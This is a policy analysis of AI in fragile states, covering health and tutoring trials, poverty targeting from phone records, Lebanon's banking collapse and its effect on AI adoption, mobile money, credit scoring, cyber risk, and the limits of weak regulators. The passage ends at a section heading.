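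In 2019 and 2020, Penda added reminders for some common conditions to its records system, using fixed rules and no AI. Korom and colleagues report that guideline adherence rose within a year from the national baseline of 40 percent to more than 90 percent. Penda was also improving its care in other ways at the time, so the rise can't all be attributed to the reminders. But a country whose clinics don't follow basic guidelines could try such reminders, or even a printed checklist, as a cheaper first step before it pays for a frontier model.

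### Scans, malaria tests and medicine supplies

AI has a better record in medicine when the task is narrow and the right answer is clear. Reading scans is the main example, and low-income countries need the help because together they have fewer than 1,000 radiologists. The World Bank cites a trial in Bangladesh in which AI screening for diabetic eye disease raised the number of patients seen per day by 39.5 percent. In Rwanda, patients were 30 percent more likely to follow a referral when AI graded their eye images on the spot than when they had to wait for a person to grade them.

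These predictive tools make up for the lack of a specialist, but a referral helps only if the patient can reach a clinic that treats eye disease.

The results of using AI to screen for tuberculosis can depend heavily on the setting. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, where the X-ray machines were already in place, software that reads chest X-rays was more accurate and cheaper than radiologists. In Nigeria, health workers took portable machines and the software to temporary lung-health camps, where they found only eight more cases than by asking about symptoms, at a much higher cost. A fragile country's results are more likely to resemble those of the Nigerian camps, because it would have to bring in the equipment.

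Two other tools help with things that weak states do badly. In Kenyan drug shops, an app checks photographs of malaria tests so that subsidies go to people who have malaria. More customers got tested, and the cost of treating each confirmed case fell. Private shops sell much of the medicine in countries where public clinics have collapsed, so this approach might work fairly well there if test kits reach the shops and someone pays for the subsidy. In Sierra Leone, software that helps decide where to send supplies increased access to essential medicines by 19 percent. This is a rare case of AI improving one of its own complements, but the software can only help distribute medicines that the country already has.

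### What AI tutors add to a lesson

The evidence on tutoring is more encouraging, partly because researchers can test what pupils have learned instead of relying on the teacher's notes. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested the Rori maths tutor in 11 Ghanaian schools run by Rising Academies, the network that created Rori. In five schools, pupils used Rori on WhatsApp for two half-hour study periods a week, while pupils in the other six had their usual study periods.

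Between February and August 2023, Rori users' scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points, while non-users' scores rose by 2.1. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a class to ahead of about 64 percent of it. Rori costs about $5 per pupil a year to run if the school already has phones.

The trial has two weaknesses that probably make the effect look too large or too certain. Rori schools lost 100 of their 336 pupils before the final test, while the other schools lost 60 of 301, and the pupils who left had lower starting scores. Henkel and colleagues reply that they compared how much each pupil improved, but that solves the problem only if weaker pupils would have improved as fast as stronger ones. They also randomised 11 schools but analysed the results as if they had randomised 477 pupils individually, which exaggerates the precision.

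It is also unclear how much of the gain came from AI, because the Rori group got an extra hour of maths a week and the other group didn't get the same hour with a workbook. These results are three years old, but the World Bank still uses them as its evidence for Ghana.

#### After-school lessons in Nigeria

The Nigerian trial is stronger because it randomised individual students. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes after-school English lessons offered at nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. Students who volunteered entered a lottery for places. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, in which they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot, while a teacher supervised. Vota (2025) reports that 800 students attended.

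The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.24 higher on the English part alone. A test written for the programme might favour students who took part, so the best evidence is their ordinary end-of-year English exam. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on that exam, though it covered much more than the lessons had. Power cuts and internet failures were common, but students could still use the chatbot in most sessions.

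This trial can't separate the effect of AI from that of extra teaching either, since the comparison group had no after-school lessons. A supervised English class without computers might have produced some of the same gain.

De Simone and colleagues equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling and calculate that $100 buys 3.2 such years, which implies a cost of roughly $50 per student. These figures reflect how little students learn in an ordinary school year as much as they reflect the chatbot's effect. The World Bank treats one standard deviation as at least 4.7 years of schooling in low- and middle-income countries. An ordinary year therefore adds at most about 0.21 standard deviations, so almost any good programme looks very effective by comparison.

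De Simone and colleagues also predict that a full school year of the programme would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. This is hard to believe because they extend the results of six weeks in a straight line, even though students chose how often to attend and learning usually slows after the easy gains.

The World Bank combined the results of six studies of AI tutoring in five countries and found an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from about 30 sessions. Three of the four largest estimates come from the trials in Ghana and Nigeria. This may be because AI tutoring helps most where teaching is weakest, which would benefit fragile countries, or because small pilots tend to exaggerate gains, as the Bank warns. Larger trials would be needed to find out which explanation is right.

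In Türkiye, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse after losing access to it than students who had never had it. They had used it to get answers instead of learning. A version designed to protect learning largely avoided the problem. This matters for weak school systems, where a ministry might hand out chatbot accounts because it has no teachers to supervise their use.

### Who gains from AI advice

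An average can hide large differences between users. In Benin City, every group of students gained, but those with better grades and those from richer homes gained most. Girls, who had started behind, gained more than boys.

The effects of AI business advice in Kenya varied more between users. Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners. Some got an adviser on WhatsApp that used OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest got a standard business guide. The adviser made no difference to average revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15 percent, while those with weaker businesses did about 8 percent worse. The owners of weaker businesses seem to have asked for help with harder problems.

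If those two figures held in a country where only a quarter of businesses were doing well, the adviser would make the average business about 2 percent worse off. This is only an illustration, and the trial used an early model. But an owner with little money is less able to recover from bad advice, and in a collapsed economy many problems, such as a supplier who can't get dollars, have no good answer.

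### Finding poor households from phone records

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor people quickly and without in-person contact, but it had no full register of them. Researchers trained predictive AI to estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone usage records. The government's Novissi programme then scored every mobile subscriber in the country and sent aid by mobile money to those rated poorest.

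The original study, by Emily Aiken and colleagues, found that this reduced exclusion errors, meaning poor people whom the programme missed, by 4 to 21 percent compared with simply choosing the poorest areas. That benefit was useful but modest. The World Bank gives the reduction as 421 percent, which is impossible and seems to be the same range with the dash missing. Aiken and colleagues also estimated that a complete household register, which Togo lacked, would have missed fewer poor people than phone data did.

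The same approach did badly in Bangladesh. The government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the poorest 21 percent of 106,000 households. Researchers surveyed how much 5,000 households consumed, then used the results to compare two ways of predicting poverty in the rest.

| Method | Share of poor households found |
|---|---|
| Visiting every household to list its possessions | 52% |
| Analysing phone records | 32% |
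| Choosing at random | 21% |

Phone records did only moderately better than chance. Six percent of households couldn't be matched to any records, and fewer than half of households thought the method was fair.

Visits are expensive, however, and money saved on them can go to poor people. In Bangladesh, if each method selected as many households as there were poor ones, 52 percent of the cash would reach poor households after visits and 32 percent after an analysis of phone records. Even if phone data were free, visits would get more cash to poor households until they used up about 38 percent of the budget, because 52 percent of the remaining 62 percent is about 32 percent. Few programmes would normally spend that much on finding recipients, but some might in a country where surveyors need armed escorts.

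Phone data are therefore most useful when nobody can go from door to door, as during the pandemic in Togo or in a war. But war also makes the data less reliable. People flee, share phones, lose SIM cards or move out of range of a working mast, so a model trained on their earlier habits may misjudge them. The poorest often have no phone. The World Bank describes the results in Afghanistan, the only one of the three countries on its last list of fragile states, as more mixed than in Togo. An aid agency could reduce the harm by using phone records to make the first payments quickly and letting people it missed apply in person.

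### What had to work already

Each of the best-known services had a good deal of help from its surroundings.

| Service | What already worked | Would the result carry over without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Penda's medical assistant, Kenya | Electronic records since 2017, trained officers, laboratories, pharmacies and a team that checks quality | Probably not. The benefit to patients was uncertain even with all of these |
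| Second opinions for health workers, Kano | Electronic records, a laboratory and physicians to correct mistakes | No. Without the physicians, bad advice would also be more dangerous |
| Rori, Ghana | Schools that open regularly, phones, mobile data and a supervised study hour | Partly, wherever a school and a phone signal still exist |
| After-school English, Nigeria | Computer rooms, internet access, trained teachers and students who could stay late | Only in the better-equipped schools |
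| Business adviser, Kenya | Smartphones, WhatsApp, suppliers and paying customers | Doubtful. The average owner gained nothing in Kenya |
| Cash aid, Togo | Phone companies that shared records, a survey to train the model and mobile money | In an emergency, if the phone and payment networks survive |

Nigeria was on the World Bank's last list of fragile states, but its two trials show only that AI can work in parts of the country with good enough power, staff and equipment. The clinics in Kano were private and better staffed than typical public ones, with a physician always available at least by video or phone. In Benin City, the researchers chose schools because they had computer rooms. Such areas can exist even in a country that is fragile as a whole, and researchers tend to work in them.

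This suggests that a ministry or donor could decide where to use AI by asking whether a particular clinic or school has what the tool needs, instead of whether the country is ready. A good charity hospital in South Sudan may be a better place for an AI assistant than a neglected public clinic in Kenya. But if AI goes only to places that already work, it will widen the gap between them and everywhere else.

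Rori has the best chance of working where the state is weak, because it needs the least support. A school with no maths teacher but a few phones and an adult to keep order could plausibly use it, though its pupils might gain less than those in Ghana. The case for AI medical assistants is much weaker. They are wanted mainly because competent clinicians are scarce, but they appear to need a competent clinician to judge their advice.

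### Testing AI in wartime

None of the clinic and school trials above took place amid active fighting, although trials in such conditions are possible. The World Bank cites a wartime experiment in Ukraine, by Dinarte-Díaz and colleagues, as evidence that online tutoring can work in difficult circumstances. The Bank doesn't include the experiment among its trials of AI tutors, so the result supports remote lessons rather than AI.

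Ukraine also had digital records to protect. In 2022 its parliament lifted a ban on storing government data in the cloud, and more than 100 state registers moved to international providers. Services kept running while the war destroyed equipment inside the country. A government whose records are on paper couldn't have done this. The move also made Ukraine more dependent on foreign companies.

Aid agencies already run schools in countries at war, so they are well placed to gather the missing evidence. They could give some classes an hour a week with the AI tutor Rori and others an hour a week with a workbook. Such a trial would be cheap, and it would show whether an AI tutor can help during a war and how much of the benefit comes from the AI.

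## What AI can do when the banking system has collapsed

The clinics and schools in those trials could pay for what they used. A Lebanese hospital may have good doctors, computers and electronic records and still struggle to buy a foreign AI service, because the banks that would send the payment or lend the money stopped working properly in 2019. Lebanon has more skilled people than most fragile countries, which makes it a good place to study how a financial collapse affects the use of AI, although the recent wars have also done damage.

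### How Lebanon lost its banks

For years Lebanese banks attracted dollars by paying high interest, then lent most of the money to the central bank and the government. The central bank used dollars to hold the exchange rate at about 1,500 pounds to the dollar, and the government used the money it borrowed to cover its deficits. This could continue only while new deposits kept arriving. When they stopped in 2019, the banks locked depositors out of their savings and stopped issuing loans, according to Gulf Times' *IMF welcomes Lebanon bank law changes as 'major step'* (2026). The government defaulted on its foreign debt in March 2020, and the pound lost more than 90 percent of its value.

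Naharnet's *IMF says more work needed on Lebanon reforms* (2026) notes that the government put the losses at about $70 billion in 2022 and that they have probably grown since. That was about 1.3 times Lebanon's annual output before the crisis, which was a little over $50 billion, and more than three times its 2022 output, which was a little over $20 billion. If the government had set aside 5 percent of 2022 output every year, repaying depositors would have taken more than 60 years.

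People who don't trust banks use cash. The World Bank estimated that dollar cash transactions amounted to nearly half of Lebanon's output in 2022. Cash leaves no record that a lender could use, and people can't use it to pay a foreign cloud provider.

### Seven years without a settlement

To repair the banks, Lebanon has to decide who bears the losses. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90, its shareholders put in $10, and its $100 of assets turn out to be worth $40. Under the usual rule, the shareholders lose their $10 first, and the depositors lose the other $50 unless the state covers some of it. Bank owners have obvious reasons to prefer another arrangement, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, insists on this order. Blominvest Bank's *IMF on Lebanon Respect for International Principles in Bank Restructuring* (2026) reproduces the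 IMF's February 2026 statement, which says depositors should lose nothing before shareholders do.

The IMF's conditions include two laws. The first, on bank resolution, sets out who decides whether a bank is restructured or closed. Parliament passed it in 2025 and amended it in August 2026 to meet nearly all of the IMF's demands. President Joseph Aoun then challenged the amended Article 3, which reopened a fight over the central bank's authority (L'Orient Today, *Bank resolution*, 2026). On October 20 the Constitutional Council unanimously annulled the article, according to صيدا اون لاين's *المجلس الدستوري أبطل المادة الثالثة من قانون تعديل قانون إصلاح المصارف* (2026).

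*لا محاسبة ولا إعادة ودائع*, a column by أيوب that is fiercely hostile to the president, quotes the Council's reasoning that the amended article had never won a majority in parliament. The 2025 wording therefore stands. The column explains that the wording mattered because the central bank governor wanted a phrase that would protect his broad powers over the banking system, and the IMF had asked parliament to remove it.

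The second law would divide up the losses. The cabinet sent parliament a draft in December 2025, but it still hasn't been voted on, and an IMF visit in November 2026 ended without agreement on a strategy. A committee of six, with two members each from the central bank, the finance ministry and the IMF, is now supposed to settle the text by the end of the year so that the law can take effect in mid-2027. MTV Lebanon's *قانون الفجوة في عهدة لجنة مصغّرة... فهل تنجح؟* lists the remaining disagreements, including how much the state owes the central bank. Another is over the capital that banks added in 2020 at the central bank's request, which the IMF wants to write off with the rest of their capital and the central bank wants to spare. Even if the law takes effect on schedule, Lebanese firms will have to do without normal banks for some time.

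### What this does to a firm that wants AI

The most immediate problem is paying the supplier. Lebanese people distinguish old deposits from "fresh" dollars, which entered the banks after the crisis. Owners of fresh dollars can withdraw them or spend them abroad freely. A programmer with a client in Paris can put his fee on a card and subscribe to a frontier model. A pharmacist with $200,000 in an old account can take out only several hundred dollars a month, which would cover a $20 subscription but not an AI system for her whole business. To pay for that system with her customers' cash, she has to find a bank or transfer company that will accept the cash and issue her a card.

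Foreign banks have also become more careful with Lebanese money. In October 2024 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, put Lebanon on its grey list of countries under closer monitoring. Some firms pay through a relative or a company abroad, but that relative or company then owns the account and can close it or fall out with the firm.

Free chatbots don't require payment, which may help explain how more than a quarter of working-age people in Lebanon can use AI, by Microsoft's estimate, even though the country has no working banks. The banking collapse does much more harm to businesses that want to build AI into their work.

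Those businesses also need finance. Suppose, for illustration, that a private hospital could save $20,000 a year by spending $60,000 on digital records and an AI system that uses them. With a five-year loan at 8 percent, it would repay about $15,000 a year and be $5,000 better off from the first year. Without a loan, it must find the whole $60,000 before it saves anything, so the project may not happen even though the technology works and the hospital wants it. The IMF (2025) says that Lebanon needs to restructure its banks to restart private credit and move away from cash.

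Even a foreign lender willing to replace the banks would struggle to judge borrowers. Firms have had few chances to build a repayment record since 2019. Older records can be misleading because many people paid off dollar loans cheaply, in devalued pounds or with frozen deposits. A loan repaid in 2020 may therefore be poor evidence that the borrower is creditworthy.

Weak courts make these problems worse. Lebanese judges went on strike for months in 2022, after the pound's fall destroyed the value of their salaries. A software developer who doubts that a court will make a customer pay will ask for the money in advance, but the customer will doubt that a court would return it if the software didn't work, so each can reasonably refuse a deal that would benefit both. Monthly subscriptions to frontier models mostly avoid this problem, since neither side risks much in any month. The adaptation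 work that the World Bank recommends, such as connecting a model to a hospital's own records, takes longer and requires more trust.

### The AI ministry and the $150 million project

The government has created a Ministry of Technology and Artificial Intelligence and is working on a national AI framework. In *Joining a race without owning a course*, an article for the Lebanese magazine *Executive*, Youssef welcomes this but finds that the government has carried out little so far. The country's digital strategy for 2020 to 2030 has no budget of its own. Rudy Shoshany, a consultant Youssef interviewed, says "there are talks and discussions, but there is no action."

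The largest sum is $150 million, which the World Bank approved in January 2026 for a Digital Acceleration Project, according to Hayek in *AI and Lebanon's Digital Transformation*. Lebanon's parliament has to ratify foreign loans before the government can spend them. The money could pay for useful digital services, but it equals about 0.2 percent of the banking losses and was not meant to repair the banks.

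| Initiative | What has happened | What is still a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and AI ministry | The government created it | A finished national AI framework |
| NUMŪ, a digital and AI skills programme | Launched in Nabatieh in January 2026 | Formal partnerships with employers, which Hayek proposes |
| Digital Acceleration Project | World Bank approval of $150 million | The services the money should pay for |
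| National data centre | Nothing yet | Construction by a public-private partnership, another of Hayek's proposals |
| AI in the town hall of Baakline | Staff have analysed old budgets, reviewed contracts and drafted procedures with generative AI | More training for staff |

Baakline has the closest thing to a result, and it came from a mayor who runs an innovation company rather than from the national programme. Youssef does not report how much time or money this saved.

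In the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, Lebanon ranks 117th of 135 countries and jurisdictions. It scores above the regional average on the spread of AI and on data quality, but well below it on government digital policy, computing capacity and online public services. The data quality score is surprising, since Youssef also reports that many public institutions still keep their records on paper. The other scores are plausible for a country where people have taken up AI without much help from the state.

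Hayek hopes private companies will supply the missing capital. In a public-private partnership, a company would build something like a data centre and recover its costs over many years of operation. His precedent is the mobile phone networks that private companies built in Lebanon in the 1990s. But Lebanon had working banks then. The government also cancelled those contracts early, in 2001, and lost the arbitration that followed. Investors who remember the cancellation will want a high return or a foreign guarantee, and either would make the data centre more expensive.

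### Mobile money in Kenya and Somalia

If the banks can't be repaired soon, perhaps people can do without them. Mobile money is the most successful substitute. Customers give cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, and receive a balance on their phone that they can send by text message or turn back into cash.

The Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched its mobile money service, M-Pesa, in 2007. Kenya had no law on mobile money, so the central bank examined the plan and let it go ahead on conditions. Full regulations followed only in 2014. Most importantly, Safaricom had to keep customers' money in a trust account at a commercial bank, where it couldn't spend or lend it. Customers no longer needed a bank branch, but because their money was still in a bank, a Lebanese company that copied this design in 2018 would have had its customers' balances frozen with everybody else's.

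Somalia's banks collapsed with the state in 1991, so when phone companies began offering mobile money in 2009, mostly in dollars, they had no working banks to hold customers' deposits. By 2018 the World Bank estimated that nearly three-quarters of people over 16 used mobile money, yet the central bank didn't license an operator until 2021. Until then customers had no guarantee that a company held a real dollar for every dollar on their phones. They relied on its reputation and its interest in keeping a profitable business.

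Kenya's success is good evidence for letting a new service start before the law is complete, but it depended on sound banks and a competent regulator. Somalia is the closer precedent for Lebanon. Its experience suggests that people can pay one another without banks and almost without a state. It is much less reassuring about the safety of savings, because a phone company could have ruined most of the country by secretly spending its customers' money.

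Lebanese transfer companies such as OMT and Whish Money already offer phone wallets. These wallets would be safer if the companies kept the dollars backing them in sound banks abroad and let an outside auditor check the total every month. A start-up could then collect small payments for an AI service through these wallets from customers without bank accounts. The start-up would still need somebody with a foreign account to pay the model's supplier.

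### Lending on the evidence of a phone

Digital payments also leave records, and lenders can use AI to turn those records into credit scores. M-Shwari, which Safaricom and a local bank launched in Kenya in 2012, offers small loans based on people's phone and M-Pesa use. A Kenyan central bank survey published in 2025 found that half of the country's financial institutions had adopted AI, mainly for credit scoring, fraud detection and customer service, according to Ngugi (2026), in *IMF boss warns global system not ready for AI cyber threats*.

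A lender first records which of its past borrowers repaid. It then collects data on how they used their phones before the loan, such as how regularly they bought airtime, how much money passed through their mobile wallets and whether their balance often fell to zero. A model learns which combinations tended to precede a default. When a new customer applies, the model compares her records with those patterns and estimates the chance that she won't repay.

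The lender then has to choose a cut-off. If it lends $100 for a month, charges $7.50 and loses everything when a borrower defaults, it breaks even at a default rate p where

100p = 7.5(1 − p)

which gives p of about 7 percent. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 150 of them would default. Lending to all of them would lose $8,625. If a model picks out 600 applicants of whom only 24 would default, the lender earns $1,920 before its other costs. It also turns away 274 people who would have repaid. The numbers are made up, but they show why lenders like these models, and why an honest person with an unusual phone record may not.

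AI credit scoring can extend credit to people whom banks ignored, but it has problems in a country like Lebanon. A new lender would have no past loans to learn from, so at first it would have almost no way to judge who will repay. In the example, getting training data this way would cost the lender $8,625. War and inflation also change people's habits, so the patterns a model has learned go out of date. The same can happen when aid agencies use phone records to find the poor.

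The largest problem for the lender in the example is finding $60,000 to lend, which a credit score doesn't supply. Banks usually get such money from depositors, but Lebanese savers have good reason not to hand over theirs, and a more accurate estimate of whether a shopkeeper will repay won't change their minds. The banks were ruined by lending most of their money to the government and the central bank, not by a shortage of such estimates. No model can recover the dollars those borrowers have spent. Whether savers trust the banks again will depend on who bears the losses and how much of their money depositors get back.

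AI scoring could still be useful before then if the capital came from abroad. A development lender could fund small loans through the transfer companies, accept early losses while it learned, and publish how many people it wrongly refused. The scheme would be modest, but it wouldn't need parliament to act first.

### Fraud and impersonation

The same cheap technology helps thieves. In Kenya, which is much more stable than Lebanon or Somalia, Ngugi reports that cyber fraud cases at banks rose from 153 to 353 in 2024 and losses nearly quadrupled to 1.5 billion shillings, or roughly $33,000 per case. Criminals there use AI to automate break-ins, make deepfakes and imitate voices, but the figures don't separate out the crimes that involved AI. Kenya's communications regulator also counted 7.9 billion "cyber threats" in eight months. Most of the threats in such totals are usually automated probes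 that fail, so the totals are a poor measure of harm.

Cash protects people from some of this, since banknotes can be stolen but not hacked. But impersonators can still exploit people who rely on cash. Many Lebanese families live on money from relatives abroad, and a cloned voice asking for an urgent transfer would sound much like a real request. Once the thief has collected the cash, no bank can freeze it. People who have waited seven years for their savings are also obvious targets for scammers posing as representatives of a recovery fund. There is little data on how often either scam happens in Lebanon.

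### The IMF's warnings about payment systems

Attacks on payment systems are rarer than fraud but could hurt everyone at once. In December 2023 a cyberattack on Lesotho's national payment system stopped local banks from sending money to one another. In 2016 hackers stole credentials from Bangladesh's central bank and used them to order transfers from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which blocked most of them, but about $101 million went through. An April 2024 IMF report by Barbosa, Chen and colleagues describes both attacks and attributes neither to AI, which suggests that attackers could already do this much without it.

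The IMF became much more worried about cyberattacks during 2026. In April its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that the world could not protect the monetary system against massive cyber risks and that "time is not our friend on this one". In May the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) described how Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system, even when used by people without expertise. Anthropic had first given it to about 40 companies for defence, and British banks got access later, according to Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund*. The IMF also said that poorer economies might be disproportionately exposed, because attackers may look for the weakest defences.

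Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, are more concerned about the scale of attacks than about new kinds of attack. Many institutions use the same software and service providers, so one flaw can expose them all. By October, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, reported that in more than 70 percent of known cases that year, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it. In 2021, the share was less than half that. They don't say how much of the increase AI caused.

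Other international financial bodies share the IMF's concern. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the largest economies, calls the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for global finance. At the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Yong (2026) argues in *When machines attack* that frontier models reduce the skill, time and money needed for sophisticated attacks.

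Barbosa and colleagues found that cyber incidents had affected financial firms in rich countries, especially the United States, more often than those in developing ones. Richer targets attract more thieves, but the true gap may be smaller than the recorded one because many poorer countries don't require firms to report attacks. The IMF's forecast that poorer countries are more exposed could still easily come true if AI makes attacks cheap enough for small targets to be worth attacking.

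The IMF's evidence on how well countries are prepared comes from a survey of central banks and supervisors that it ran in 2021 and repeated in 2023, well before Mythos. It covered 74 emerging and developing economies, half of them low-income:

- 47 percent had a national cybersecurity strategy that covered the financial sector.
- 49 percent had rules for reporting incidents.
- 27 percent included cyberattacks in their financial stress tests.
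- 8 percent had mapped the main technical and service connections between their financial institutions.

The average score on the IMF's preparedness index, which runs from 0 to 5, rose from 2.8 in 2021 to 3.0 in 2023. More than a fifth of the countries scored below 2. Real preparedness could be lower than the scores suggest, because supervisors were describing their own work and a strategy on paper may have little effect in practice.

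In a country like Lebanon, a cyberattack would threaten the little trust that has returned. Barbosa and colleagues found that smaller American banks lost about 5 percent of their deposits in the 18 months after a cyberattack. Lebanese savers can withdraw their old deposits only in small monthly amounts, but they can withdraw fresh dollars at any time. Having been locked out once, they would probably do so faster than Americans did. The central bank could start with the map that 92 percent of the surveyed countries lacked. When most payments go through a handful of banks and transfer companies, it shouldn't take long to find out which of them depend on the same software and whether any could keep paying people if it failed.

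## Whether weak regulators can oversee AI

Central banks tend to be among the better-staffed public bodies in a weak state, but most uses of AI fall under other agencies, such as data-protection authorities, health ministries and courts. Many of these have nobody who has ever tested software. These agencies cannot realistically supervise a frontier developer in California. They can still check much of what their own governments buy, because the most useful checks require caseworkers and good contracts more than AI experts.

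### The five tasks of oversight

One government used AI to decide who was entitled to subsidised grain. The system denied grain to a 67-year-old widow because it wrongly matched her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. According to the World Bank, journalists and campaigners later found that the software's flawed decisions had excluded thousands of people.

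To correct this, a state has to know that the system exists, test it, investigate complaints, order a remedy and enforce it. The table shows roughly what each task requires.

| Task | Staff | Money | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is in use | A clerk who keeps a register | Little | A duty on agencies and vendors to report their systems |
| Testing it | A statistician and people who know the service | Moderate, and again after each major update | Access to the system's decisions and to the people affected |
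| Investigating harm | Caseworkers, and sometimes a software specialist | A steady yearly budget | The right to demand records and question officials |
| Ordering a remedy | A lawyer or judge | Little | Authority over the agency or company, and independence from both |
| Enforcing the order | Court officers | Little at home, a lot abroad | Fines, suspension or blocking |

The first task, telling people when a machine has made a decision about them, costs little, but many states neglect it. Almost all of the 121 economies in a World Bank database have a data-protection law, yet only 43 require this notice. A widow who doesn't know that software refused her will argue with the clerk, who may not know why it did.

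Testing sounds like the most technical task, but it can be quite simple. Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of the refused families were in fact entitled to grain. If the true share is about 5 percent, and the regulator wants to be 95 percent sure of an answer within 2 percentage points, it needs to visit *n* randomly chosen families, where

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02²

which is about 456. At an assumed $20 a visit, the test would cost around $9,000. The visitors would need to understand the grain programme, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

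Investigators sometimes need the code, which a vendor may refuse to show. Some trade agreements, including the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, restrict a government's right to demand it. The African Continental Free Trade Area's digital protocol lets regulators inspect algorithms when the public interest requires it. In the widow's case, though, the records of the two men would have been enough without the code.

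Whether a regulator can enforce its rules depends largely on what the offender has within the state's reach. Kenya's data-protection commissioner could suspend Worldcoin in 2023 because the company was scanning people's irises in Kenya. Italy fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €20 million, but the World Bank reports that the fine has not been enforced and the company has not deleted the data. After a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, Meta said it might leave the country. Meta would lose far more by leaving Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people, than by leaving South Sudan.

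The Philippines used a simpler method. In January 2026 it blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. xAI added safeguards, and the government lifted the block five days later. A block requires little more than an order that telecom companies will obey. But it also cuts off people who weren't misusing the chatbot, so it works best when it's short.

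When a ministry breaks the rules on AI, the regulator can act against it but may be afraid to. Even strong states can fail to oversee their own use of AI. In the Netherlands, an AI-driven system led to false accusations of child-benefit fraud that affected 26,000 parents, and the scandal eventually brought down the government. In a country without a free press or an independent parliament, the accusations might have continued.

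### How much capacity regulators have

The World Bank's evidence on oversight comes partly from its 2026 survey of governments. Its figures on budgets and enforcement come from work it published in 2025.

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection authorities that "strongly disagree" that their budget is sufficient | 43% in low-income countries, 15% in high-income ones | 2025 publication |
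| Implementation and enforcement of data-protection rules | Below the Bank's minimum in every income group | 2025 assessment of 53 economies |
| Governments with no way, or only basic ways, to evaluate the AI they use | 80% of low- and lower-middle-income economies | 2026 survey |
| Governments with formal guidelines on officials' use of generative AI | 17% of low- and lower-middle-income economies | 2026 survey |

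Every agency wants more money, so the first figure would mean little without the comparison with rich countries. The enforcement result relies on regulators' own answers, and they have some reason to overstate their performance, so actual enforcement may be worse.

The 80 percent figure is the most worrying. By "basic", the World Bank means monitoring whether a project is being carried out and how much people use it. A ministry could therefore report that its benefits software had handled 90,000 applications without knowing how many it got wrong. More than half of the lower-income governments had no evaluation at all. The survey covers only 24 lower-income economies. The Bank wrote to 129 economies in total, and 57 answered the main questions. The results probably make fragile countries look better than they are, because a government in collapse is less likely to fill in a questionnaire.

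In its chapter on regulation, the Bank recommends a precautionary approach, with safeguards in place before harm can spread. This advice is much more cautious than Gill's foreword, and by the Bank's figures, few poor governments could follow it today.

Regulators can learn about AI by running a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product for a limited time under the regulator's supervision. Sandboxes in Rwanda, Mauritius and four other countries taught officials how AI systems work. But running one for financial technology has cost between about $25,000 and more than $1 million, and where the regulator is passive, the companies can end up writing the rules. An agency that can't keep up with the complaints it receives should probably deal with those before starting a sandbox.

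International comparisons provide little information about the weakest states. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, rates the readiness of 24 countries to deal with the risks of frontier AI. It uses 22 indicators and draws on public documents up to August 2026. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and only three are lower-middle- or low-income.

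Those three do about as well overall as the upper-middle-income group, but three countries are far too few to show that the pattern holds more widely. Their score on institutions, for example, rests on 12 ratings, so changing one rating moves the result by 8 percentage points. The method also favours governments that publish a lot, since a measure counts only if the researchers can find evidence of it.

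The comparison is more useful as evidence of gaps in the stronger countries. Only about a quarter of the 24 have stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, and fewer than 30 percent have them for recognising one another's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing decisions across borders. Weak regulators that hope to rely on these services from abroad will often find that they don't exist yet.

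### Where officials really make the decisions

Even a regulator with enough money may overlook the places where important decisions about AI are made. *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), a study by the UN's development agency (UNDP), draws on workshops and other work in eleven countries and territories. It finds that many of the most consequential decisions about AI happen in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software updates, or when civil servants use AI without clear guidance. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), based on assessments of 26 countries, likewise describes AI entering government through purchases and vendors' platforms. Neither sample is representative of fragile states, but governments in those states can just as easily buy AI before passing laws on it.

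In Trinidad and Tobago, which is not on the World Bank's last list of fragile countries, officials and others told UNDP that procurement could serve as a control on AI before any AI law exists. A ministry can refuse to pay until a vendor has explained what data the system uses and shown that it works on local cases. This suits a weak state because the ministry can withhold payment instead of going to court. The ministry still needs staff who can judge the vendor's answers and won't take bribes to accept bad ones.

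This control can fail if officials apply it too late. The World Bank warns that vendors often get in through cheap pilots, partnerships and donor packages, which bypass normal procurement. By the time officials write a contract, the ministry may already depend on the system. Officials therefore have to ask the questions before the pilot and again after any update, since a ministry that tested the software in March may be running a different model in June.

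Small countries find it especially hard to keep up. GovInsider's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* argues that automated surveillance outpaces "any three-person regulator" in small island states, leaving them with the legal right to govern but not the practical ability. GovInsider is a trade publication, and the article provides no measurements to support this argument. But several such states, including Tuvalu and Kiribati, were on the Bank's last list, and their regulators may have fewer than three people.

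#### Informal use

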